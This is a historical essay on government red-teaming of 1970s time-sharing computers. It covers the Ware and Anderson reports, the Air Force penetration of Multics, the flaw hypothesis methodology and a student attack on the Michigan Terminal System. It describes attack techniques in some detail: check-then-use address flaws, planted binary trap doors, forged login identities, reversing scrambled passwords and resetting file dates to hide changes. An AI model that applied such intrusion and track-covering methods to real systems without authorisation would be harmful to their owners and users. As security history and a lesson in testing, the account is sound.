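# Government adversarial testing of computer systems and its spread to software security and AI evaluation

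## Why governments began attacking their own computers

In adversarial testing, authorised people try to make a system fail as an enemy would, instead of checking that it does what its specification says. American government bodies began doing this to their own computers in the late 1960s, having people they trusted attack the systems and report how they got in. Software companies later took up the practice, and since about 2018 AI developers and government institutes have applied versions of it to AI models. The practice began because computers that many people could use at once had arrived, and the US military could not safely use them in the way it wanted to.

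Adversarial testing can find flaws that ordinary functional testing misses. Suppose that two people's programs share one computer's memory, and the maker promises that neither program can disturb the other. A functional tester runs both and passes the machine if both finish with the right answers. An adversarial tester writes a program to read the other program's part of the memory. If it succeeds, the attacker gets whatever the other program was working on, yet the machine still passes the functional test because reading damages nothing. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) describing this gap in 1967, when several products on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading there.

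The term "red team" comes from Cold War gaming, in which one group of American players, the red side, played the Soviet Union against a blue side. These games tested plans and strategies, and the red players had to think like a particular opponent. From about 1970, people who attacked computers were called "tiger teams". A tiger team was a small authorised group that tried to break a computer system's security. Its members had to find a flaw in a real machine and show that it could be exploited, which didn't require imitating a particular opponent. People in computing began using "red team" for their own attackers only later.

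### Many users on one machine

Early computers ran programs in batches. Users handed in punched cards or tape, the machine ran one program after another, and users came back later for their printouts. Time-sharing, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did much to develop around 1960, let many people use one computer at once, each at a separate terminal. A programmer could correct a mistake on the spot instead of waiting hours to learn that a run had failed. By 1963 MIT's system could serve up to 24 users at a time.

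Time-sharing also put different people's programs and data in main memory together, while the users sat out of sight of each other and of the operators. This mattered little at a university. But anyone holding secrets had relied on a computer serving one user at a time, so that staff could clear it before the next, and time-sharing ended that arrangement. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, observed that time-sharing replaced visible, manual controls with invisible ones inside the operating system, the program that runs all the others.

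Most systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against someone deliberately trying to get past the controls. A time-sharing system has to protect its users from each other's faulty programs to be useful, but Anderson rejected the argument that it would therefore protect them from spies too. A faulty program hits a weak spot only by chance, whereas an attacker can study the system, find the one case its designers overlooked, and exploit it.

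The US military felt this most because it marks information as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and clears each person up to some level. A multilevel system is a computer that holds information some of its users aren't cleared to see. Seven of the ten Air Force organisations that described their needs for a 1972 study wanted to run such systems online. None could do so safely if users could also write programs, so they bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, wiped machines between uses, or cleared everyone for the most highly classified information on the computer.

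*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that these workarounds cost the Air Force alone about $100 million a year. The Air Force was spending about $342 million a year on data-processing staff and equipment, to which the study added $5 million for physical security. The workarounds raised the cost of a system by between 10% and more than 100%, and the study took 40% as a cautious average. If the $347 million total already includes a 40% mark-up, the same work without it would have cost about $248 million, or $99 million less. (A footnote loosely describes the extra cost as 40% of the total, which would be about $139 million.) The 40% average is a judgement by people who were asking for a research budget, but even half the estimated cost would have been about six times the $8 million they wanted for their main development programme.

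### Warnings from 1967 to 1970

The problem came into public view in April 1967, at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. Willis Ware, a senior computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much work for the government, opened a special session on it. His paper, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), described how information could leak from a typical shared computer through staff, hardware, software and, above all, communication lines. Soldiers would call this a security problem and civilians would call it a privacy problem, and Ware thought the civilian version was less clearly defined. The paper also raised the possibility that a foreign intelligence service might consider a computer network worth a professional attack.

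Ware also had practical evidence for his worry. RAND staff had by then carried out some penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the government, in which they tried to get around the systems' controls. Ware later told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the operating systems of that decade were "Swiss cheese in terms of security loopholes".

Peters spoke next and was openly identified with the NSA, which was rare for the secretive agency. Peters told the audience that a designer must treat users' programs as hostile. The operating system had to guard against them, and someone with authority had to approve it. For that approval to mean anything, the code with unrestricted access to memory had to be small enough to test thoroughly. Peters expected a properly designed system to cost perhaps 10% more than a barely acceptable one, an estimate that proved much too optimistic.

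Historians have usually dated the multilevel problem from this session, but *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (Misa, 2016) puts its start earlier. The journal introduction *Computer Security, Part 2* summarises Misa's argument that engineers faced the problem in the early and middle 1960s, on the Q-32 time-sharing system at the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off, and on RYE, a system inside the NSA. On this account, the main change in 1967 was in who could discuss the problem.

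A large defence contractor soon proposed to sell spare time on an IBM mainframe to commercial customers while the same machine was in use on a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department found that it had no policy on this. In October 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, set up a task force under Ware, with members from the NSA, the CIA, the Defense Department, contractors and universities. Its report of February 1970, which became known as the Ware report, applied the rules for paper documents to computers. Every user, terminal and file would carry a flag showing its level, and the system would refuse any request to read a file above the user's level, so a person with secret clearance could open secret and confidential files but not top secret ones.

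The task force saw that this simple rule would be hard to enforce. A calculation can produce a result more sensitive than the figures that went into it, so flags would have to change as a job ran. The task force also noted that operating systems were too large to test under every condition that might arise. This weakens the case for relying on functional testing for security, because an attacker needs only one condition that nobody tried.

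The report had little effect at first. In a note on *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) recalled that it remained classified for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979. Anderson suspected that it might even have done some harm, because it listed criteria that a secure system must meet but could not list enough of them, so a system could meet every one and still be insecure.

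### The DIAOLS tests

Meanwhile the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the armed forces, was trying to build what the Ware task force had described. In 1969 it was running an information system, later named DIAOLS, with encryption and access checks. The agency wanted to use the system at several classification levels and developed an expanded version on GECOS III, an operating system for General Electric mainframes. After testing this version extensively in-house, the DIA let teams from across the intelligence community test it from July 1971 until August 1972.

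Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* quotes an NSA history that calls the result a disaster for the DIA. The teams had broken GECOS so thoroughly that "the penetrators were in control of it from a distant remote terminal". Some people proposed further tests, but DIAOLS was never certified for multilevel use. The agency's own testing had not prepared it for outsiders who were trying to take over.

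The verdict comes second-hand from a 1998 history, and the quoted passage names no individual flaw. flyingpenguin's *NSA Top Secret History of Computer Security* describes the release of a draft by an unknown author under a freedom of information request, and that draft is very likely the same history. Still, the outcome fits what other testers were finding in the same software. It also mattered well beyond one agency. In October 1971, three months into the tests, the military bought 35 mainframes for $46 million for its worldwide command and control system, and these ran a special version of the same operating system, by then spelled GCOS. The sale did not include multilevel use.

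### What the Anderson panel concluded

In February 1972 Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division commissioned a new study. He complained that the Ware report described problems and offered almost no solutions. James P. Anderson, a consultant with a small company in Pennsylvania, ran the study with a panel drawn from the NSA, universities and defence contractors. They finished in September, and their report is dated October 1972.

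The panel studied what it called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the machine. Guards, locks and encrypted lines do not stop such a person, who already has access to the system. Schell (2015), in an essay first published during the Cold War, drew on personal experience of penetrating systems undetected and judged that a normally competent computer professional could carry out such an attack.

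No tiger team known to the panel had ever failed, though some failures may have gone unreported. The targets were also easy, because their designers had assumed that commercial customers would face no deliberate attack and had built controls to contain accidents. Even so, the panel thought little of tiger teams as a method, and Anderson gave three reasons. Results depended heavily on who was on the team. If the owner fixed every flaw a team found, nobody could tell how many others remained. And if a team found nothing, the only safe conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

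The panel also had evidence about repair. After one successful penetration, the user and the manufacturer of a large system had spent 10 to 15 man-years over six months making and testing more than 250 changes to its operating system. A second exercise then broke into the repaired system with less than one man-week of effort. The panel set that experience beside its own estimates for four ways of treating an existing system:

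| Treatment of the system | Cost to the owner | Estimated cost of breaking in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite parts of the operating system | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | blocked |

By these figures, half a million dollars of repairs raises the attacker's costs by only $5,000. The $8,000 figure is based on the assumption that at least one unknown flaw survives and that a skilled person can find it within three months. The panel described only one repaired system, and attackers had broken into it much faster than that. The panel therefore reached its best-known judgement, that patching known faults was "futile" for achieving multilevel security. It meant patching without a better technical foundation than anyone had in 1972, a condition that later accounts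 tend to omit. It left open whether rewriting selected parts of a system might be worthwhile.

The foundation it proposed was the reference monitor, an idea that Schell had formulated. Picture a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or other program. Each cell lists what that user or program may do there, such as read, write or execute. Whenever a program tries to touch anything, the reference monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the attempt. The panel set three requirements for it:

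- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, with no exceptions.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement makes it possible to check the other two. A tester can only sample security code that is scattered through a large operating system. If all of that code is in one small piece, which the panel called the security kernel, people can hope to examine all of it and show that it matches a precise model of the rules. Errors elsewhere in the operating system may still crash the machine, but they should no longer expose secrets.

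GCOS III illustrates the panel's three requirements because it failed all of them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But to do something like read a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off, so the check did not apply to every access. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely. Anderson cited the successful penetration exercises against the system as evidence that it could be tampered with.

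The panel acknowledged several limits of the proposal. A reference monitor depends on the system identifying each user correctly, the hardware working, and someone guarding the building and the communication lines. The people who write it must also be trustworthy, because a programmer at the manufacturer could plant a trap door, a hidden way past the controls. The panel noted that computer centres installed manufacturers' updates without question. It knew of no such attack but saw no technical obstacle to one, so it wanted security-cleared staff to write the kernel in a secure setting.

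The reference monitor later shaped the Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 grading criteria. In 1972, however, nobody had yet built such a system, so "blocked" in the last row of the table was a forecast. The panel thought the best starting point was a machine whose hardware already checked each program's access to memory. It named Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT whose designers had made security an explicit goal, but Air Force testers soon broke into Multics as well.

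## The Air Force penetration of Multics

The Air Force Data Services Center ran computers in the Pentagon for users at every level from unclassified to top secret. It wanted to put all these users on one time-sharing system, to avoid paying for separate machines and for encrypting lines that carried only unclassified work. In February 1972 the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division identified Multics, by then a Honeywell product, as a candidate. The Air Force proposed a research project to make Multics more secure, but Honeywell declined because it thought the system was secure enough already. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the Air Force then attacked the system to get evidence that it needed substantial improvement.

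Paul Karger was a second lieutenant who had worked on Multics as an MIT undergraduate. Roger Schell, the major who commissioned the Anderson study, had worked on it as a doctoral student. They reported their results in June 1974 and reprinted that report with their 2002 retrospective. Few detailed accounts of such tests from the period are public, because managers whose systems had failed seldom let testers publish them.

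### The plan and the rules

The testers suspected that Multics had a sound design but a piecemeal implementation. Their combined time amounted to less than one person working half time, so they aimed to find just one flaw in each of three areas: hardware, software, and procedures such as passwords and audit records. In each area they guessed at a weakness, confirmed it, and developed an attack using a duplicate machine at the Rome Air Development Center in New York State. They then ran the attack on the machine at MIT, which developers used to build new versions of Multics while other people did ordinary work on it. The testers tried to behave like real agents, reading or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing.

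The testers' main rule was to cause no real harm to any system. The Air Force bought computer time at MIT and at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix under contracts that specified security testing, so the attacks were legal. The testers kept their notes, program listings and decrypted passwords in a safe approved for top secret papers, and encrypted their attack programs when they weren't using them. They did not publish until the flaws they described had been repaired.

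These rules did not prevent accidents. In June 1972 the testers tried an attack based on an out-of-date program listing and crashed the system, and the maintenance staff blamed the crash on a disk error. In October they had to retype another attack at MIT because the connection between the two sites was poor. Their typing mistakes crashed the MIT machine twice in one day, though the testers never crashed the Rome machine.

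### Flaws in the hardware and the operating system

Multics stored programs and data in units called segments, each with a list of who could read, write or run it. The processor was supposed to check permission every time a program touched a segment. Multics also sorted code into eight "rings". Ring 0 held the most privileged part of the operating system, users' programs normally ran in ring 4, and a program could enter a more privileged ring only at approved points. The machine at MIT, a Honeywell 645, had no hardware for rings, so software had to simulate them.

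To look for hardware failures, the testers wrote a program called the subverter. Once a minute it tried one of 22 operations, most of which the processor should have refused. In 1,100 hours of running over a year, it made about 69,000 attempts, and no security component failed. But the testers did find a design error in this work. If a program arranged certain instructions in exactly the right places across two segments, the processor would read or write a third segment without checking permission. Honeywell staff said informally that engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then made the same change at every other site.

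The testers also found three software flaws, although they had planned to stop at one. The first involved requests to ring 0, in which a user's program had to supply an address where ring 0 should put its answer. The system checked that the user had permission to write there. The testers constructed an address that changed after the processor looked it up, so it pointed to a harmless location during the check and to a protected one when ring 0 looked it up again to write the answer.

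MIT's programmers independently blocked this trick in February 1973, the same month the testers identified it, but their fix covered only one kind of address. MIT researchers then searched the operating system for other cases where something could change between being checked and being used. According to Van Vleck, one of the designers of Multics, they found at least eight that an attacker could exploit.

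The other two flaws came from an attempt to make Multics faster. A routine that reported errors such as division by zero ran with permission checks switched off. The original design confined such routines to ring 0, but entering and leaving ring 0 for every error was slow, so the designers moved this one into the user's ring. Its safeguards were adequate only against accidental bad calls. If it received an invalid call, it saved the processor's registers (its small internal stores) in memory and jumped to a routine that would halt the system. But it took the addresses for both the save and the jump from registers that the user could set. An attacker could therefore jump to a chosen instruction, or write into protected memory, with the checks still off.

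The designers had originally locked the register that determined where the routine saved its data. They unlocked it because the lock made some programming languages very hard to implement. They then began searching ring 0 for code that depended on the lock, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that such a search would miss something, and found this routine. The designers had made each change for an ordinary engineering reason, but the combination was dangerous.

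### False identities and altered records

Once the testers could write to protected memory, they could get around the procedural controls. Multics recorded each user's name at login, keeping one copy for printing and another to check against the permission lists. The testers changed only the second copy, so a tester could have the powers of a system administrator while the list of logged-in users still showed his real name.

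This also gave them the password file, which they thought was of little use to someone who could already read everything else. Multics stored passwords only in scrambled form. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck recalls writing the scrambling code, which squared each password and threw away some of the bits. The attackers had to try only a few hundred values to reverse the scrambling. At a meeting at Honeywell, they handed Van Vleck a slip of paper with his own password on it.

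Multics also recorded when someone last used or changed each segment, and MIT's library staff checked these dates to find unauthorised changes. The testers couldn't easily stop the system from recording a new date, so they put the old one back afterwards. They did this with a routine meant for restoring files from backup tapes, which was mistakenly left open to ordinary users. They had to wait up to several minutes before using it, because Multics updated the dates late and would otherwise have overwritten the date they put back.

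### The trap doors

A trap door can preserve an attacker's access even after existing flaws are repaired. The testers planted trap doors to find out whether quality checks would catch them and whether Honeywell would ship them to customers.

The testers put a trap door into a ring 0 routine on the 645 at MIT. The added code compared 72 bits supplied by the caller with a secret key, and if they matched, it copied any word in ring 0's memory to any other location there. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible 72-bit keys, so there was almost no chance of triggering it by accident. The testers altered the binary code, which left no trace in the program listings. They took on the identity of a library maintainer, changed the stored copies, reset the dates and waited for the next system tape. They had first used a different routine, but moved the trap door when they learned that programmers were about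 to recompile that routine, which would have erased the change. In spring 1973 they briefed Honeywell, which recompiled the affected routine so that the trap door would not reach other sites.

The testers made another change on MIT's development system for the 6180, Honeywell's newer Multics machine. They left it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it a working trap door. Honeywell distributed this one to customers with the operating system, and the testers confirmed that it had reached the Data Services Center's machine in the Pentagon basement. Their 1974 report hinted at it only briefly, saying they had inserted "a change which could have included a trap door" in software that went to every 6180 site. Nobody found the change until about a year after the report.

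Karger and Schell say that the altered routine was discovered during a security audit at General Motors, when it returned an odd error. Harry Quackenboss, who was at the General Motors site, gives a slightly different account on Multicians, a website of recollections by people who worked with Multics. He remembers a call from Honeywell's developers, who asked him to try a particular command and then told him about the change. As he recalls, the routine reported that it had given a segment the most privileged ring settings but had not actually done so. In both accounts, the altered code had reached a customer in a harmless form. Van Vleck wrote that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180, which is correct only if harmless ones are excluded.

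Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, makes the stronger claim that Honeywell could not find the trap door even when it knew the trap door existed and how it worked. He says it was fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. But he does not distinguish between the two machines, and Honeywell removed the trap door on the 645 after the briefing. The joint accounts of 1974 and 2002 do not repeat the claim.

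A customer could try to remove a binary trap door by recompiling the whole system from source code, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for this purpose. The 1974 report described a way around that defence. An attacker could alter the compiler, the program that turns source code into binary, so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled the operating system. The altered compiler would also add the alteration to any new copy of the compiler. The testers did not build such a compiler, but estimated that it would take perhaps five times as much work as their other attacks. Ken Thompson later built one for an early version of Unix and described it in a 1984 lecture, crediting an "unknown Air Force document" that turned out to be the testers' report.

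### Cost and access

The testers estimated their costs afterwards, because they had kept no accounts at the time. They considered the figures conservative, meaning that the true costs were probably somewhat lower:

| Task | Hours to find | Total hours | Computer charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware access bypass | 60 | 73 | $280 |
| Address that changed after the check | 1 | 30 | $330 |
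| Jump with checks switched off | 0.5 | 2.5 | $20 |
| Write through the unlocked register | 0.5 | 88.5 | $550 |
| Forged user identity | 5 | 15 | $120 |
| Trap door on the 645 | 5 | 18 | $80 |
| Access to the password file | 1 | 30 | $180 |
| Total | 73 | 257 | $1,560 |

The total is less than seven 40-hour weeks, not counting the time spent writing the subverter and unscrambling the passwords. Finding everything in the table except the hardware bypass took 13 hours. More than half of the total went into turning the attacks into convenient, reliable tools.

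A story later circulated that the attacks had worked only because the testers had privileged access. Karger and Schell reply that they had both left the Multics team months before anyone considered the exercise, and that they used no privileged accounts at MIT or Phoenix. Both sites routinely sold computer time, and any user at MIT could read the Multics source code. They did use privileged accounts at Rome, to show that an attacker could rehearse on a duplicate system, and at the Pentagon, to confirm that the altered code had arrived.

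This answers the story as told, but the testers' knowledge did give them an advantage. They estimated that the work required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience as a Multics programmer, which fairly describes someone like Karger. An outsider would have needed time to learn the system, but a foreign intelligence service could have taken that time and bought or borrowed access to another Multics machine for practice.

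### Honeywell's response

The 6180 enforced the rings in hardware, which stopped the software attacks that had worked on the 645. But one of the subverter's tests crashed the 6180 the first time an analyst from the Electronic Systems Division logged in. A brief look at the software then revealed several flaws, each of which gave access to all the information on the system.

One of these came from the move to the new hardware. The 645 had used a separate table of segments for each ring, and programmers merged these tables for the 6180. The merged table held two entries for a set of highly privileged routines. Only one entry refused ordinary users, so a user could reach the routines by giving the other entry's number directly. The testers had a working attack less than five hours after spotting this. Schell cites it as a case of repairs creating a new vulnerability.

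In September 1973 a Phoenix newspaper carried a Honeywell press release saying that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" its security. This was false, and Honeywell had not cleared the release with the Air Force as its contract required. On 14 September the testers used the new flaw to make the operator's console at Honeywell's own Phoenix plant print an unauthorised message that quoted the release. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

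The exercise got the Air Force the improvements it wanted. Honeywell contracted to add security enhancements that labelled every user and every segment with a classification level. Multics then prevented users from reading above their level or copying information to a lower one. Schell put the loss of speed at less than 1%. Honeywell included the labels in the standard product, so application developers had to make their programs work with the new controls. This version later received a B2 grade under the Orange Book.

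The Data Services Center eventually installed six Multics machines. Van Vleck says two of them held information at more than one classification level. Everyone who used the machines that processed classified information had a clearance. The 1974 report had recommended restricting use in this way to people with secret and top secret clearances, on the assumption that they would not attack the system. The centre had originally hoped to serve uncleared users as well, but the testers thought Multics could not do so safely without a deeper redesign.

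### The case for a new kernel

The testers had not examined input and output, process management or the administrative interfaces, and they had no doubt that more flaws existed. A larger team could have looked for them, but finding none would have proved little, as the Anderson panel had argued. Some old flaws were gone from the 6180, but it had new ones. Trap doors made the problem worse, because a tester without the key can run the altered code any number of times and see nothing wrong. Schell calculated that trying every possible program on a large computer would take longer than the sun will last.

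The testers instead backed the small security kernel that the Anderson panel had proposed. Multics already had much of what a reference monitor needs, since its hardware checked access to segments and its rings protected the innermost code from tampering. Its main failing was its size. Van Vleck puts ring 0 at about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, with another 10,000 in trusted programs outside it. Much of the code in ring 0 was there for speed, not security, and designers would have to move it out before anyone could hope to check the rest. A smaller kernel would also leave the Air Force with far fewer programmers to vet.

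Van Vleck writes that the developers drew a similar lesson, that repairing errors one at a time could not guarantee a secure system. The testers still accepted in their retrospective that penetration testing can find some kinds of flaw for repair, and by 2002 Karger was working in an IBM laboratory that did such testing.

The evidence that a kernel would work on a large system was much weaker than the evidence against the existing Multics. A laboratory kernel of about 1,000 instructions ran on a minicomputer in 1974. Schell reports that a tiger team failed to break it, but by his own argument this failure proves little. The Air Force, Honeywell, MIT and the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, began designing a kernel for Multics. Early prototypes suggested that this could halve the size of ring 0 but would make the system noticeably slower.

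The Air Force stopped the work before anyone could settle the question. *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements of the World Wide Military Command and Control* (Shafer, 1978) traces the decision for the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. In June 1976 the Defense Department told the auditors that the Air Force planned to fund multilevel security through fiscal year 1981. On 4 August the department's research director told the Air Force to defer $1.3 million of its research budget, and on 23 August the Air Force Systems Command ordered the Electronic Systems Division to end its computer security programme. The Air Force had already spent more than $9.1 million on the programme.

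Schell, who had managed the programme, did not think money was the whole explanation, because the Air Force also ended parts that still had funds. He complained that officials wanted examples of enemy agents caught in the act, which were almost impossible to get. He had an obvious interest in defending his own programme, but Shafer also thought the programme was promising and blamed its end on the lack of a central office responsible for multilevel security. The Army and Navy had been waiting for the results.

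In December 1976, four months after the order, a panel of the Air Force's scientific advisers concluded that multilevel security would become increasingly important. By then the Air Force was breaking up most of the team. The Electronic Systems Division proposed a new plan in 1977, but the plan did not directly address large general-purpose computers, and Multics never got its kernel.

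## How testers search a system for flaws

Karger and Schell had attacked Multics by guessing at weaknesses and then checking their guesses. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (1974), the RAND researchers Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood called the techniques of the day "quite primitive" because they consisted mainly of people reading source code by hand.

Staff at the System Development Corporation (SDC), the RAND spin-off, turned this kind of guesswork into a procedure, the flaw hypothesis methodology, while testing their clients' computers. Testers list suspected flaws from a system's documents, rank them, check them, and generalise from the ones they confirm. Weissman (1995) gives the fullest account in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a guideline for the Navy from when the Orange Book required penetration tests for its higher grades. Clark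 Weissman had described the method in an SDC report in 1973, and Richard Linde followed with a conference paper, *Operating System Penetration*, in 1975. Irvine and Levin, in *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*, credit Linde with developing the method, but Weissman claims it as his own.

### What the team needs

The team starts with the system's source code and documents, including its security rules, design and operating manuals. The vendor also supplies a separate copy of the system and leaves it unchanged during testing, because if the vendor kept repairing the copy, the testers' findings would no longer apply to the product. Using a separate copy also protects ordinary users, since a successful test can delete files or crash the machine.

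The test plan then specifies whether the attacker is an outsider, who has to break in, or an insider, who already has an account and tries to exceed its privileges. Weissman considers a hostile insider the worst case for a highly secure system. The plan also specifies whether the testers may run their own programs on the system ("open box") or only send it inputs from outside ("closed box"). Open-box testing suits a general-purpose system like Unix, where any user can write programs.

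Finally, the plan limits the staff and time for the test. In Weissman's model test, four people work for six months, a total of 24 person-months. Checking suspected flaws takes a third of that, and management, training and the final report together take another third.

### Generating suspected flaws

The testers study the system and then meet to attack it on paper. In Irvine and Levin's version, each person becomes the team's expert on one component and lectures the others about it, and nobody may criticise an idea during the discussion that follows. Weissman lists ten sources of ideas, which he calls flaw generators:

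1. Flaws that people have found in similar systems.
2. Parts of the design that the documents leave unclear.
3. Ways around a control that everything else relies on.
4. Incomplete interfaces, and memory that the system unintentionally shares with users.
5. Departures from the stated security rules.
6. Starting conditions and assumptions that may not hold.
7. Oddities of the particular system.
8. Operating practices, including ways to trick the operator.
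9. The tools and working practices of the system's developers.
10. Coding errors.

Weissman considers past flaws among the best places to start, although much of the record was secret or belonged to vendors. For the third generator, testers choose a critical control, such as the password checker, and draw a graph of everything it depends on. They then ask whether a user could change, bypass or deceive each item in the graph.

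Interfaces are a productive place to look for flaws because designers often divide up the parts of a system without making anyone responsible for the boundaries between them. TENEX, a time-sharing system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had such a flaw in its password check. The system compared a guess with the real password one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, but a user could detect when the comparison reached a page of memory that wasn't loaded. An attacker could put the first character of a guess at the end of one page and the rest on an unloaded page. If the system tried to load the second page, the first character was right. The attacker could then shift the guess so that its second character was at the end of the first page, and test that character the same way. For a password of eight letters, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from 26⁸, or about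 209 billion, to 8 × 26, or 208.

A class exercise on the Burroughs B6700 computer shows how testers can exploit a false assumption. Only compilers could produce executable programs on this machine, and if any other program altered an executable file, the system relabelled the file as data. As UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) explains, the testers suspected that the system could not detect changes made while a file was on tape. They copied their own program from one tape to another, changing its label to "compiler" as they did so. After reinstalling it, they could use it to make altered code executable and give themselves extra privileges.

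Coding errors come last on the list. Weissman does not think they are a promising target, because many are typing mistakes with no pattern. He makes an exception for errors in tools that generate code, since the same mistake may appear throughout the system.

### Ranking and checking them

The testers write each suspected flaw on a one-page sheet that says where the idea came from, what the weakness might be and how to test it. They rate its likelihood and the damage it could do as high, medium or low, which gives nine ranks from high-high to low-low. They also estimate how much work it would take to demonstrate the flaw, as a rough guide to how easy it is to exploit. Here are three invented examples:

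| Suspected flaw | Likelihood | Damage | Work | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A routine checks an address, then reads it again before using it | High | High | Medium | Check first |
| An attacker could break the cipher protecting the passwords | Medium | High | High | Postpone |
| A very long file name jams the printer queue | Medium | Low | Low | Check if time remains |

Postponing work on the cipher makes sense for a team with six months, but a foreign intelligence service might have years. The ranking therefore reflects how much time the testers have as well as the danger. AI researchers now automate a similar step. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model scores proposed attacks from 0 to 1 for novelty, feasibility and detail.

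The team divides the sheets among its members by expertise. They do most of the checking by reading the code and documents and reasoning about whether the flaw exists, and they spend at most a few days on each suspected flaw. They save live tests mainly for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing. A live test should be a short program that shows the flaw is real, because building a polished attack takes time away from finding other flaws. The team meets daily, and a confirmed flaw often moves related suspicions up the list.

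Weissman gives typical figures for a six-month test of a system with weak security. The team writes about 1,000 sheets, checks only the 400 with the highest priority and confirms 50 to 100 flaws. So between one in eight and one in four of the checked suspicions are right, and the team confirms a flaw for every one or two person-weeks of work.

### Generalising and eliminating flaws

Once testers confirm a flaw, they ask why it exists and where else the same cause might have produced one. In a test of IBM's OS/VS2 operating system, Linde traced a simple coding error to shared code that programmers had used in many places, and this led the team to all the copies of the error.

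Testers also look for flaws that are minor alone but serious in combination, a technique called "beading". In one attack that Weissman calls legendary, testers combined three individually harmless flaws. The first let a user place an instruction in the system's own memory while debugging a program. The second left the wrong address behind when a copying operation failed, and the third let the user's program keep running before the copying finished. Together they made the system write the instruction over its own map of memory, and the testers took control of the machine.

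Researchers at UC Davis compared four later guides to penetration testing and criticised three for paying too little attention to generalisation. A team that skips this stage may repair one instance of a flaw and leave the rest.

In the last stage, elimination, the testers recommend repairs and the vendor makes them. Coding errors are usually easier to repair than design flaws. If a repair is impractical, the testers can suggest outside protection, such as admitting only users with higher clearances. The accrediting official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Repairs can introduce new flaws, so Weissman wants testers to treat the repaired system as a new release and test it again. Like the Anderson panel, he accepts that repeated patching is a losing strategy, but he argues that most products improve in small steps.

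### Students against the Michigan Terminal System

*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, 1980) describes how a graduate class at the University of Michigan tried the method on the university's main time-sharing system, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The class had 12 students and worked for one semester. The university's computing centre invited the attack, provided the code and internal documents, and had its staff lecture on how the system worked. The students took the position of ordinary users who knew the system well. They had used it for years but had no formal experience of penetration testing.

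Their most instructive flaw was in how the system checked requests. A program asking for a service supplied a list of addresses where the system should put its answers. The system checked that every address was in the user's own memory, but the list was in the user's memory too. The students exploited this with a routine that read a line from a file and returned the line's number and length:

1. As the address for the line number, they gave the location of another entry in the list, the one that held the address for the line length.
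2. The routine checked all the addresses, found them acceptable and read the line.
3. It stored the line number, which overwrote the address for the line length. The students had chosen a line number that was also an address in a protected area.
4. It stored the line length at this new address. The students had made the line exactly as long as the number they wanted to put there.

They could now write anything to the protected area, which held each user's identity and privileges. Changing a particular bit there turned off the software protection, and a program could then turn off the hardware protection too. The flaw closely resembles the Multics flaw in which an address changed after the system had checked it.

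Once the students understood that this area controlled everything else, they looked for other ways to reach it and ignored parts of the system that an attacker could use only after taking control. They found several more routes, as well as ways to get free computer time, a rare sequence of instructions that crashed the system, and passwords in memory that any user could read. Their direct attacks on the file system failed.

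The students kept written reports of their suspicions, including the ones they rejected, but published no count of hypotheses or confirmed flaws. They wrote that they had found "only a few critical flaws" and concluded that the system, once repaired, offered excellent security. But they were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended, which gives reason to doubt that conclusion.

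### Catalogues of known flaws

The Michigan students had to rediscover a trick that was already in print. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards published a study of three operating systems, including TENEX, by researchers at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, sorted operating-system flaws into seven classes:

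| Class | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Incomplete parameter validation | The system checks only the first of a chain of commands |
| Inconsistent parameter validation | One routine accepts a blank in a user's name and others reject it, so nobody can withdraw that user's access to a file |
| Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data | The system reads the password list into memory that a user can see |
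| Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | A user changes an address after the system has checked it |
| Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | The system runs a user's program because it has the same name as a system program |
| Violable prohibition or limit | A user exceeds a limit in the manual and crashes the system |
| Exploitable logic error | The system fails to count a wrong password if the user presses the interrupt key just after entering it |

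One example in the fourth class is a routine that overwrites its own data because a user told it to store a result there, which is essentially what happened at Michigan. A tester with the catalogue could search a new system for each class in turn.

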